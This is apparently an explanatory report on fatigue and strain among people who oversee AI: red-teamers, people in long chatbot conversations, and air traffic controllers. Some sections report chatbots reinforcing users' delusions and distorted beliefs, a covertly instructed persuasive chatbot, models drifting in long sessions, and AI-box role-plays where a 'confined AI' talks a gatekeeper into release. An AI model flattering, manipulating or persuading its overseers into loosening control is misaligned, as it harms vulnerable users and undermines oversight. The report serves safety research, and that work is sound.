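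Zhang and colleagues then presented their findings to 14 content workers, and moral injury was among the three problems the group agreed with least. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the vote provides little evidence about red-teamers. The evidence is too weak to support Pendse and colleagues' claim that this research and press accounts demonstrate traumatic distress among red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues also rely on Zhang and colleagues' study, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three works, so they are not three independent confirmations.

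The best-known first-person account is by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that red-teaming "takes a deep emotional toll". They expected to remember one violent image for far too long. People with strong reactions are more likely to publish them, but confidentiality agreements may keep others who have suffered from speaking. Many red-teamers are new to the job. In *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming in China or worked closely with it, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Harm that takes years to develop would be hard to see in such a group.

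### Anthropic's largely positive testers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report a more positive experience. They had 324 American crowdworkers carry out 38,961 attacks on language models, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. They report that the attackers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, based on "surveys and informal feedback".

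The paper's mood ratings, however, come from people who read and judged finished transcripts, and it gives no figures for the attackers. Fifteen of these reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, averaging 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed" on a scale from 0 to 4. Pendse and colleagues describe the ratings as measures of red-teamers' wellbeing, but according to their own theory, reviewing is less harmful than attacking.

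Working conditions were also unusually good. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a transcript and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. The attackers chose their own topics and decided after each set of five conversations whether to continue. About 50 of them produced 80 per cent of the attacks. Anyone who found the work upsetting could leave early, so the feedback may come mainly from people who liked it.

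### Distress before and after a session

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured testers' distress directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are often stereotyped as less able. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that stereotype.

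Distress and negative mood both rose sharply, with effect sizes of about 1. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group's standing, while positive mood and personal self-esteem did not change detectably. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant asked to stop ten minutes early, but 14 said the session was too short.

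People can evidently find this work upsetting and still want to continue. Those who enjoyed it in Ganguli and colleagues' study may therefore also have been distressed, and those who were distressed in Kim and colleagues' study may still have wanted to do it.

Failed attacks could also cause distress. One participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot agree that they were inferior, while others were relieved when it refused. These accounts fit the idea that playing the attacker adds to the strain of reading the output, but the experiment can't confirm it because no comparison group read the same output without prompting it. Most red-teamers also don't spend their sessions inviting insults to their own group, so their work may be less upsetting. However, the researchers had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted more strongly.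 Participants had access to counselling for a week afterwards and none reported lasting distress, but a single session can't show the effects of a year of this work.

### Whether strain weakens the test

A worn-out red-teamer may fail to trigger a problem in the model, leaving nobody aware that it exists, whereas a worn-out reviewer may overlook a problem already on the screen. Strain could make red-teamers miss problems in several ways. Researchers have observed some of the behaviour involved but have not shown that strain causes it.

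| Possible failure | Measured or reported | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the worst topics | Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics in a sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's attacks | Distress kept people away from them |
| Rating harm as milder after long exposure | One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened can cloud judgment | Red-teamers' standards drift |
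| Repeating known approaches | Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one pattern with new words | Strain makes people less inventive |
| Stopping early | One of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants did | Strain cuts tests short |

The gap in topics may be a side effect of protecting testers. Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, so nobody had to test the subjects that most people would rather avoid. A company can still let testers choose their topics, then compare the finished tests with a list of required topics and offer the missing ones to people who have agreed to work with that kind of material.

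A drift in ratings would be hard to detect because red-teamers and reviewers already disagree a great deal. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks had been, and compared their ratings with the attacker's. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Trying to ignore distress could also affect ratings. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants tried to keep their feelings out of their ratings, and made themselves label an answer safe if it cited facts or statistics, even when it felt discriminatory. A conscientious tester might therefore underreport harm. Kim and colleagues did not check these ratings against an independent standard, so it is unclear whether they were wrong.

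Ganguli and colleagues attribute the repetitive attacks to pay rather than exhaustion. Most attackers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so they had an incentive to finish quickly. Paying by the hour would remove that incentive and probably some of the pressure. Kim and colleagues' participants became more skilful after their first success, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness over 45 minutes.

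Pendse and colleagues cite research that persistent, uncontrollable stress can reduce creativity, and suggest testing whether red-teamers discover more when they are better cared for. One way would be to plant known weaknesses in several models that are about equally hard to attack. Red-teamers would attack the models in random order over a working day, and researchers would count how many different weaknesses they found in the first hour and in the fourth.

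### Protections from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues collected protective practices from four occupations that share parts of the red-teamer's job. They give the following evidence for them.

| Practice | Occupation | Evidence in that occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the role: a routine that separates the person from the character after a session | Actors | Cases of actors who took on a character's thoughts or nightmares; advice from theatre teachers |
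| Debriefing: talking with others about how the role felt | Actors | Advice from theatre teachers |
| Varied assignments | Therapists and social workers | A recommendation to mix the types of case each person handles |
| Personal limits, and rituals before and after viewing | Conflict photographers | Guidance from practitioners |
| Support from colleagues | Content moderators | A survey in which those who talked to colleagues were less distressed |

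The cases from acting suggest that a role can stay with a person, but they don't show that a routine prevents this. Only the survey of moderators measured outcomes, and even its results may reflect that less distressed people find it easier to talk. In the same survey, using mental health services had no clear link with lower distress. Pendse and colleagues call for controlled trials.

Several of these practices are easy enough to try before the results of such trials are available. A red-teamer who works from home could use a separate computer account for attacks and log out of it when they finish. Teams already discuss which attacks worked, so they could also discuss how it felt to carry them out. Red-teamers from different companies might also be able to support each other, because confidentiality agreements cover the weaknesses they find but may not prevent them from discussing their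 feelings.

Red-teamers improve with practice and differ widely in skill, so moving the best ones to other work for variety could leave some weaknesses undiscovered. A company could reduce this risk by keeping them on adversarial work but varying the subject or persona, though this would help less if someone needs a rest from playing an attacker.

The right to refuse an assignment is a simpler protection, but testers may not be able to use it in practice. Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teamers employed by the company whose model they test have more job security than contractors, but still may not be able to say no. A company could let people decline a topic without giving a reason, and keep those refusals out of performance reviews.

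Employers should also be careful not to treat unused support as proof that staff are well. At a 2023 hacking conference, over 2,000 volunteers tested models and nobody used the on-call therapists, so the organisers concluded that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that stigma and other barriers keep people from using support. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support. One interviewee had not felt affected enough to join wellbeing sessions, while another said that such sessions were not open to outside contractors.

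### What automation leaves for people to read

Automated attacks should relieve the burden of playing the abuser, which Pendse and colleagues consider distinctive, because software can write and send attacks without anyone having to imagine them. Even a prepared list of prompts helps. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to use prompts that someone else had written.

But someone may still have to read the results, and these can be more concentrated. Anthropic's attackers rated about 35 per cent of their attempts as successful. Suppose a red-teamer holds 60 conversations a day at that rate. About

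60 × 0.35 = 21

of them end in harmful output. If software carries out the attacks and passes on only the successful ones, a person who reads 60 transcripts a day sees harmful output in all 60, nearly three times as many. The job becomes more like content moderation, and the limits on exposure that moderators ask for become more relevant.

Automated scoring can also reduce how much people have to read. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues used a model to score how harmful each answer was. Its scores tended to match the attackers' own ratings, but varied widely among attacks that people had rated the same. Newer models may do much better. People would still need to read a sample to check the scores, and the most useful sample would include the cases that are hardest to classify.

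Pendse and colleagues predict that automation will leave people with the strangest and most disturbing material, because software will handle the kinds it has already learned. Gillespie and colleagues worry that employers will then spend less on looking after the few people who remain. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were confident that software could never replace their judgment, but their confidence is poor evidence of what current models can do. A company that automates its attacks can check how much this helps its testers by recording how many harmful transcripts each person reads per week before and after the change.

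## People in long conversations with chatbots

A long conversation with a chatbot may change how a person thinks. Researchers question models for hours about why they did something, office workers argue over a plan with a chatbot all afternoon, and some people confide in the same chatbot every night for months. They may become worse at judging the chatbot's responses because the conversation is long, its arguments are persuasive, they are tired, or they have become attached to it.

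Readers of a transcript can rarely tell which of these causes made a person give in. Someone who gives in at three in the morning after six hours of conversation may have faced all four. Experiments can separate the causes, and the clearest experiment on tiredness comes from research on police interrogation.

### A night without sleep

Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 students work at a computer and warned them never to press the Escape key, because this could destroy valuable data. About a week later, the students returned to spend a night in the laboratory. Half slept for eight hours and half stayed awake. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a summary of their visits that falsely stated they had pressed the key, and asked them to type their name to confirm it. Anyone who refused saw the statement again, with more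 encouragement to sign.

| | Slept | Stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44 | 44 |
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed at the first or second request | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

Students who had stayed awake had 4.5 times higher odds of signing at the first request. Mood differences did not seem to explain this. The effect was larger among students who tended to give quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles.

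Repeating the request also worked on people who had slept well. Of the 36 rested students who refused to sign at first, nine signed when asked again, which more than doubled the number of false confessions in that group.

Every student was innocent, so the experiment measured only how readily people accept a false claim. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that sleep loss might also produce more true confessions. If so, tired people may agree more easily without becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. The students also didn't know the consequences of signing, and most people lose less than a whole night's sleep before talking to a chatbot.

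Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, cite another experiment in which Scherr and colleagues found similar results, but call this evidence preliminary. They add that nobody has established how tired a person must be for the effect to appear.

Lost sleep can also affect what people remember of an event. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016), young adults went without sleep for one night, and young adults and adolescents had only five hours in bed on seven nights. In both age groups, people who had lost sleep were more likely than rested people to include misleading information they had received after an event in their answers about it. A tired person who questions a chatbot could similarly come to remember the chatbot's version of earlier events, although the experiment did not involve a conversation.

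### Interrogations that ended in false confessions

Real interrogations can last much longer than any experiment. In *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, Drizin and Leo (2004) collected 125 American cases in which later evidence proved a confession false, for instance by showing that the suspect was in jail at the time of the crime. In the 44 cases where they could determine the interrogation's length, the median was 12 hours and the average 16.3, and 37 lasted six hours or more. Studies of routine American interrogations suggest that over 90 per cent last less than two hours.

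These figures do not give the rate at which long questioning produces false confessions. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many innocent people the police questioned for six hours or more, including those who never confessed. The 37 false confessions would be more than a third of the total if there were 100 such people, but about 1 in 270 if there were 10,000. Drizin and Leo explain that no American organisation collected this data.

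They argue that a random sample of interrogations would be as little use for studying false confessions as a random sample of healthy people would be for studying lung cancer. But researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients with people who did not have the disease. The 44 interrogations are compared only with routine ones, which is a poor comparison because 81 per cent of the 125 false confessions were to murder, and police probably question murder suspects for longer. Length also depends partly on how long a suspect resists, because a confession usually ends the interrogation.

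Long interrogations also tend to deprive people of sleep. Krizan and Curran mention Danial Williams, a sailor who was questioned for 11 hours and, between five and six in the morning, falsely confessed to a murder. His case can't show whether the length of the questioning, the lack of sleep or the pressure mattered most.

### Long questioning without pressure

In *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of long questioning from the effect of pressure to give in. In two experiments, they asked students whether they had committed offences or unethical acts. One group had to answer 32 repetitive questions after every denial, but believed that frequent admissions would lead to a meeting with a police officer. Each student in a second group was paired with one in the first and answered the same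 extra questions as that partner, whatever they admitted or denied. A third group had no extra questions.

Afterwards the students worked on unsolvable word puzzles for as long as they liked, up to 30 minutes. Across both experiments, the group under pressure persisted for 8.5 minutes on average, the group with only the extra questions for 10.0, and the third group for 10.9. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant. When the researchers excluded participants who had guessed the purpose of the study, the pressured group also gave up sooner than the group that had answered the same number of questions.

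In the second experiment, some students did the puzzles before the interview. This was meant to wear them down, but they did not admit to more offences than the other students.

These experiments are modest evidence that pressure to choose wears people out more than answering questions for a long time does. But giving up on a puzzle is not the same as judging badly, and someone who has just had an unpleasant interview may give up because they want to go home rather than because they are worn out. The experiments also assume that self-control is a resource that runs out, and large replications have weakened the case for that idea.

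### Fourteen minutes of argument

A persuasive chatbot can change people's minds in minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal, discuss it by text with a person or AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

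On average, the models shifted opinion by about 14 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by about 8 points. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, debaters shifted it by about 10 points, though the improvement may be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades better than trained debaters mainly because it can supply more information in the same conversation. In one condition, they made the AI write at a debater's speed and length. It wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294, and people waited about a minute and a half for each reply instead of less than a second. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the trained debaters. The number of turns barely changed, from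 6.5 to 6.4, so it does not explain the AI's advantage.

Changing one's mind is not a mistake in itself, and these policy questions have no agreed right answer. But the experiments also suggest that people are poor at noticing false claims. Whether people felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. If people who are not tired can barely tell true claims from false ones over 15 minutes, fatigue can hardly make them much worse at it.

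The AI also influenced how much people gave to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Unlike most participants, auditors have reason to be suspicious, so the 14-point figure may not apply to them.

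### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed people for much longer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people received a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot for another eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

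| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a scale of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

Long use of a chatbot therefore does not in itself make people give in to it, but the eight weeks contained very little argument. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject at all. When it came up, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

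Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure increased persuasion. One third of the covert group used the chatbot in ways that gave it more opportunities to persuade them. They had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't build up over repeated conversations, because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations.

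So a conversation can be persuasive without being long, and weeks of ordinary use with an occasional nudge have little effect. The effect of hours of concentrated argument is still unclear. Neither team randomly assigned people to shorter or longer arguments, or compared tired people with rested ones. A suitable experiment would vary both the length of the argument and how tired people are. It would also have the model argue for true claims as well as false ones, since tired people may agree with more claims of either kind.

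### Models that get worse as conversations go on

A long conversation can also go badly because the model's responses get worse, even if the person stays alert. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article on chatbots and mental health, gives several examples, including one from 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and temporarily capped their length.

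OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. It tested two versions of GPT-5 on 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversations got longer, but the October version was more stable, so developers can evidently fix at least part of this problem.

The University of Oxford describes an audit, SIM-VAIL, in which software held 810 conversations with nine models while playing users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. Risk often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the simulated user's problem. Newer models did much better. When the researchers replaced a single worrying reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer.

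Simulated users don't get tired in the human sense, so human fatigue can't explain why these conversations got worse. They probably got worse because each reply built on the ones before it. The audit deliberately put models in difficult situations, so it doesn't show how often conversations with real users get worse in this way.

### Role-plays with a confined AI

In the best-known attempts to test whether people can resist an AI for hours, a person played the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wanted to challenge the idea that people could simply keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played a confined AI and tried, by text chat, to persuade a volunteer "gatekeeper" to let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason or none. The first two gatekeepers both let him out, though they had been confident that they would refuse.

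Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, explaining that he disliked the person he turned into when he began to lose. He won three of the five games overall. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, but even if they had been, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in because of a good argument, two hours of pressure or the thought that it was only a game. Other people have since played and posted their results, but someone who wins with a surprising argument has more reason to write about it than a gatekeeper who says no for two hours. So the published games can't show how often gatekeepers give in.

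Players have also reported strain. In 2013, a user called Tuxedage on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, described losing one game and winning two, and found them emotionally draining. Tuxedage played the AI, so this account is closer to those of red-teamers who act as abusers than to those of people who, like the gatekeeper, have to resist persuasion. It isn't evidence that strain made a gatekeeper's judgment worse.

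### Attachment and delusions

In January 2023 another LessWrong user, blaked, described falling in love with a character played by a chatbot after several days of conversation. Blaked understood how language models work and had been dismissive of them. By then, blaked was also debating with the character whether it was ethical to keep it confined, and concluded that they might have been unable to resist letting it out if it had been a true general AI.

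This is only one person's account, but it suggests technical knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from attachment. It also differs from the persuasion experiments, in which people talked to a stranger for a few minutes and had no relationship to lose by disagreeing.

Morrin describes far more serious cases, in which a minority of users drifted over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. In August 2025 a 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had appeared several times to support his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly watching him.

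A delusion harms both the person and their judgment, but these cases do not establish that the conversations caused the delusions. Becoming ill may lead someone to sleep less, withdraw from other people and talk to a chatbot for longer. But Morrin also lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal as possible effects of heavy chatbot use. If both are true, sleep loss and long conversations could make each other worse.

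Morrin acknowledges that anecdotes are not enough and calls for clinicians to collect suspected cases and, with consent, link transcripts to health records. People in very different states of mind can write similar things, so transcripts alone would not be enough. Researchers could also ask people after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue. Those questions would also suit people who interview AI models for a living.

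### How often conversations weaken users' judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week of ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions and messages. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

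| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
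| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

The first figure is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

Most of the conversations that could distort beliefs became more problematic as they went on. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In some conversations, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user. Claude more often agreed with something the user already believed than made things up. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret.

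Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. A company therefore can't rely on satisfaction scores to detect when a conversation has begun to weaken someone's judgment.

Signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This may be because attachment makes people easier to influence, but people may also become attached more easily to a chatbot that always agrees with them. Many of the severe examples had 30 or more exchanges, but this is weak evidence about the effect of length because a longer conversation also gives a classifier more text in which to find a problem.

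The rates are uncertain. The classifiers' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard for something so rare. If the classifiers wrongly marked just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because the first screening step discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and people who regretted a decision may never have come back to tell Claude.

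### Slower chatbots and better-informed users

Limiting a chatbot to short, slow messages is the safeguard with the clearest experimental support. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the AI became markedly less persuasive. A company could impose the same limit when staff question a model about a serious decision. However, the limit reduces the number of true claims as well as false ones, so it would help most when there is reason to distrust the model.

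Telling people that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Teaching people about AI may help more. Velez and colleagues cite a study by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief lesson helped protect people from political persuasion by AI. Whether such a lesson would still help after several hours, or after weeks of growing attachment, is a separate question.

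### Session limits

Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations was a product change rather than a controlled test, and it addressed the model's behaviour, not the user's tiredness. None of the experiments described above tested whether a time limit preserves people's judgment. A one-hour limit would not have prevented the changes of opinion that occurred in 14 minutes. It should help more when a conversation would otherwise run into the night, or when the model becomes less reliable.

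Ending a chatbot conversation suddenly may harm the user. Morrin notes that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt help from a crisis line. This evidence is indirect, because a chatbot is not a therapist and people who leave therapy early may already be doing badly. Still, a chatbot could warn users before they reach the limit and direct anyone in distress to a person. Someone who questions a model for work could use the last few minutes to write down what they have established and what they still need to check.

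### Commitments made beforehand

Before the conversation starts, people could write down their view and what they will refuse to do. The persuasion experiments suggest that recording an opinion is not enough. Everyone rated the proposal beforehand, yet 48 per cent of those who had opposed it supported it after talking to the AI. The first two gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's role-plays also gave in, though they had been confident that they would refuse. Neither case properly tests commitments, because nobody compared people who made one with people who did not.

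A more useful commitment would specify what evidence would justify a change of mind and which decisions the person will not make during the conversation. It should still let the person accept the model's argument when it is right, because a rule of rejecting every argument would make people ignore true claims as well as false ones.

### A second reader

A second person could follow the conversation and support the user, as a coach supports a police negotiator. This person has had no time to become attached to the chatbot and may be better rested. The SIM-VAIL result suggests stepping in early, before several replies have built on a bad one. However, the audit tested replacement replies in simulated conversations and did not test human readers.

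The reader would also need a narrow task. If an AI makes 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes, checking them all at two minutes each takes more than an hour. The reader could check only the three or four claims on which the decision depends.

### Decisions postponed until after rest

Frenda and colleagues' experiment provides the best reason to sleep before making an important decision. But it compared rested and sleep-deprived people, and did not test whether a tired person who postpones a decision makes a better one the next day.

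Much of the persuasion also remains after a night's sleep. In a smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, but only after five to ten months. Few decisions can wait that long, so people would have to use a shorter delay to check the chatbot's claims without its help.

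People may also be poor judges of when they need the delay. Frenda and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as very sleepy were much more likely to sign, so asking people how sleepy they are may be worthwhile. But Krizan and Curran report that how sleepy people feel only partly matches how badly they perform. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to train overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, but this training may help the most tired people least. An employer could instead set a fixed rule, such as no irreversible decisions late at night or in the same session as the model's arguments for them.

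## Air traffic controllers and the design of shifts

Air traffic controllers have worked under fixed rules about rest for decades. They follow aircraft on radar or from a tower and must notice when two get too close. Regulators limit how long they can do this without a break, how long they can stay on duty and how soon they can return. No other monitoring job described so far has such detailed rules. This makes the rules an obvious model for companies that need people to oversee AI systems day and night, though detailed rules may be based on custom or negotiation rather than on evidence that they prevent mistakes.

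### British limits on controllers' hours

Britain's current limits appear in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021) and took effect in March 2022.

| | Standard British limit |
|---|---|
| Longest time controlling traffic without a break | 2 hours |
| Break | 30 minutes in total, during or after the 2 hours |
| Longest duty period | 10 hours, or 9.5 at night |
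| Rest between duty periods | 12 hours |
| Night duties in a row | 2 |
| Rest after one or two night duties | 54 hours |

Controllers who start before six in the morning may work no more than 90 minutes at a time. After six days in a row, or 50 hours of duty within six days, they must have at least 60 hours off. Employers must also provide a reasonably quiet break room away from the operations room.

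When traffic is light and intermittent, however, controllers may work for up to four hours and then take an hour's break. This makes sense if heavy work tires them, but less so if the danger is boredom, since a quiet sector is more like Mackworth's clock than a busy one is. Studies of airport screeners support the British approach, because the screeners' detection fell over time only when images came quickly. But they had an image to judge every few seconds, whereas a controller at night may have nothing to do for long periods.

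The limits come from a compulsory scheme that Britain introduced in 1992. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Policy on Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021), the scheme was a response to concerns that some controllers worked excessive hours and that some shift patterns could cause fatigue. The limits are no longer strictly binding, and an employer can ask the regulator to approve different ones. An employer that adopts the standard values does not have to supply scientific evidence for them. The two-hour limit has long been used, but neither document cites an experiment that compared it with a shorter or longer one.

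### Three hours' sleep before a night shift

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs air traffic controllers in the United States and sets many of their rules. In December 2023, after press reports of exhausted controllers and a series of close calls between aircraft, the FAA asked three experts on sleep and fatigue to examine controllers' schedules. They delivered their report, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, in April 2024.

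The panel's main concern was the "2-2-1" schedule, in which a controller works two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift. Each change of shift type moves the start of work earlier. The midnight shift begins on the evening of the second morning shift, often only eight hours after that morning shift ends. Controllers work five shifts in about four days, then have 80 hours off.

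The panel argued that this schedule makes adequate sleep nearly impossible, because people have to sleep in the late afternoon, when the body clock keeps them awake. In a survey published in 2001, controllers reported sleeping an average of 8.0 hours before an afternoon shift but only 3.5 before a midnight shift. A NASA study in 2012 found that controllers slept 3.3 hours before a midnight shift, and that 70 per cent of those who regularly worked such shifts had caught themselves about to doze off at work during the previous year.

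The schedule was still common in 2024. Of the 21,118 midnight shifts that controllers worked that January, 69 per cent began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift. The records also appeared to show breaches of the existing limits. In the first ten weeks of the year, 442 shifts began after less than eight hours off. One controller worked on all 70 days, almost always at night, which the rules allowed. The panel warned that its analysis was exploratory and could not explain these patterns.

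There is good evidence that the schedule reduces controllers' sleep, and losing most of a night's sleep reliably slows people's reactions. The evidence that it causes mistakes in air traffic control is weaker. In the 2012 study, 18 per cent of controllers reported an operational event in the past year, and 56 per cent of those thought fatigue had contributed. That is about one controller in ten, but the figure depends on people correctly identifying the causes of their own mistakes. The panel knew of no specific error or accident linked to the breaches it found.

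Some of the FAA's own experiments had found that people performed no worse on the 2-2-1 schedule than on the alternatives. The panel objected that those alternatives, such as five nights in a row, were also tiring. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish which schedule would be better, and CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024) reports that the panel did not propose a replacement. The panel also did not endorse a particular length of watch. American controllers nominally work up to two hours before a break, and the panel suggested studying whether a shorter or longer limit would be better for different times of day and kinds of facility.

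### New rest rules and too few controllers

The head of the FAA acted on the report at once. In April the FAA (2024) ordered ten hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, effective within 90 days. The controllers' union warned that this could leave gaps in schedules and create new risks, according to Reed Smith's *FAA addresses air traffic controller fatigue*. In July the FAA (2024) and the union agreed on ten hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime. They would apply these rules as they negotiated the next year's schedules.

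Under these rules, a controller who finishes at 2 p.m. can no longer start a midnight shift at 10 p.m. the same day. The American rules are still much looser than the British ones, which require 54 hours off after a night duty.

The union's worry about gaps was reasonable. The National Academies report *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) found that 31 per cent of facilities were more than 10 per cent below the FAA's staffing standard in 2024. Many night shifts have only two controllers in an area, so if one calls in sick, the other may have to work without a proper break. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2025), describes a similar problem in Japan, where regulators introduced fatigue rules without recalculating how many controllers were needed. It argues that stricter limits without more staff lead to more frequent breaches.

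The shortage of controllers has not produced an obvious rise in errors. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow 8.6 times per million operations in 2023, compared with an average of 10.3 in 2017 to 2019. The National Academies committee said it could not draw conclusions from such trends about accident risk due to controllers' actions without more complete information. The FAA could match its confidential incident reports with work records to see whether errors are more common after short rests.

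In May 2026 the FAA published a plan that cut its staffing target to 12,563 controllers (FAA, 2026) from 14,633 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*). The agency had about 11,000 fully certified controllers. Its shortfall fell from about 3,600 to about 1,600, mostly because the target changed.

The FAA plans to manage with fewer people partly by having each controller spend more time at a post. Barchart's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target by 2,000 amid automation push* gives the planned average as five hours in an eight-hour shift, up from four. That is not extreme by British standards, since two hours on and 30 minutes off would allow

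8 × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 6.4

hours. What matters for fatigue is how the five hours are divided up, and whether controllers lose breaks or only idle time. The FAA also expects automated scheduling to reduce overtime. The union had no say in the plan and disputes the staffing model behind it, according to FLYING.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, reports that in October the FAA and the union agreed to track controllers' working time and match schedules more closely to traffic, in return for a 2.8 per cent pay rise. The agency had also hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, but they won't relieve the shortage soon because certification can take more than two years.

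### Accidents between breaks

The evidence for particular limits comes mostly from other workplaces. In 2003 Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald published an analysis of injuries at an engineering plant where staff had a 15-minute break after every two hours of work. They counted the injuries in each half-hour of the two-hour periods. The risk rose steadily and was about twice as high in the last half-hour as in the first. The pattern was similar on day and night shifts and did not seem to depend on how far into the shift people were.

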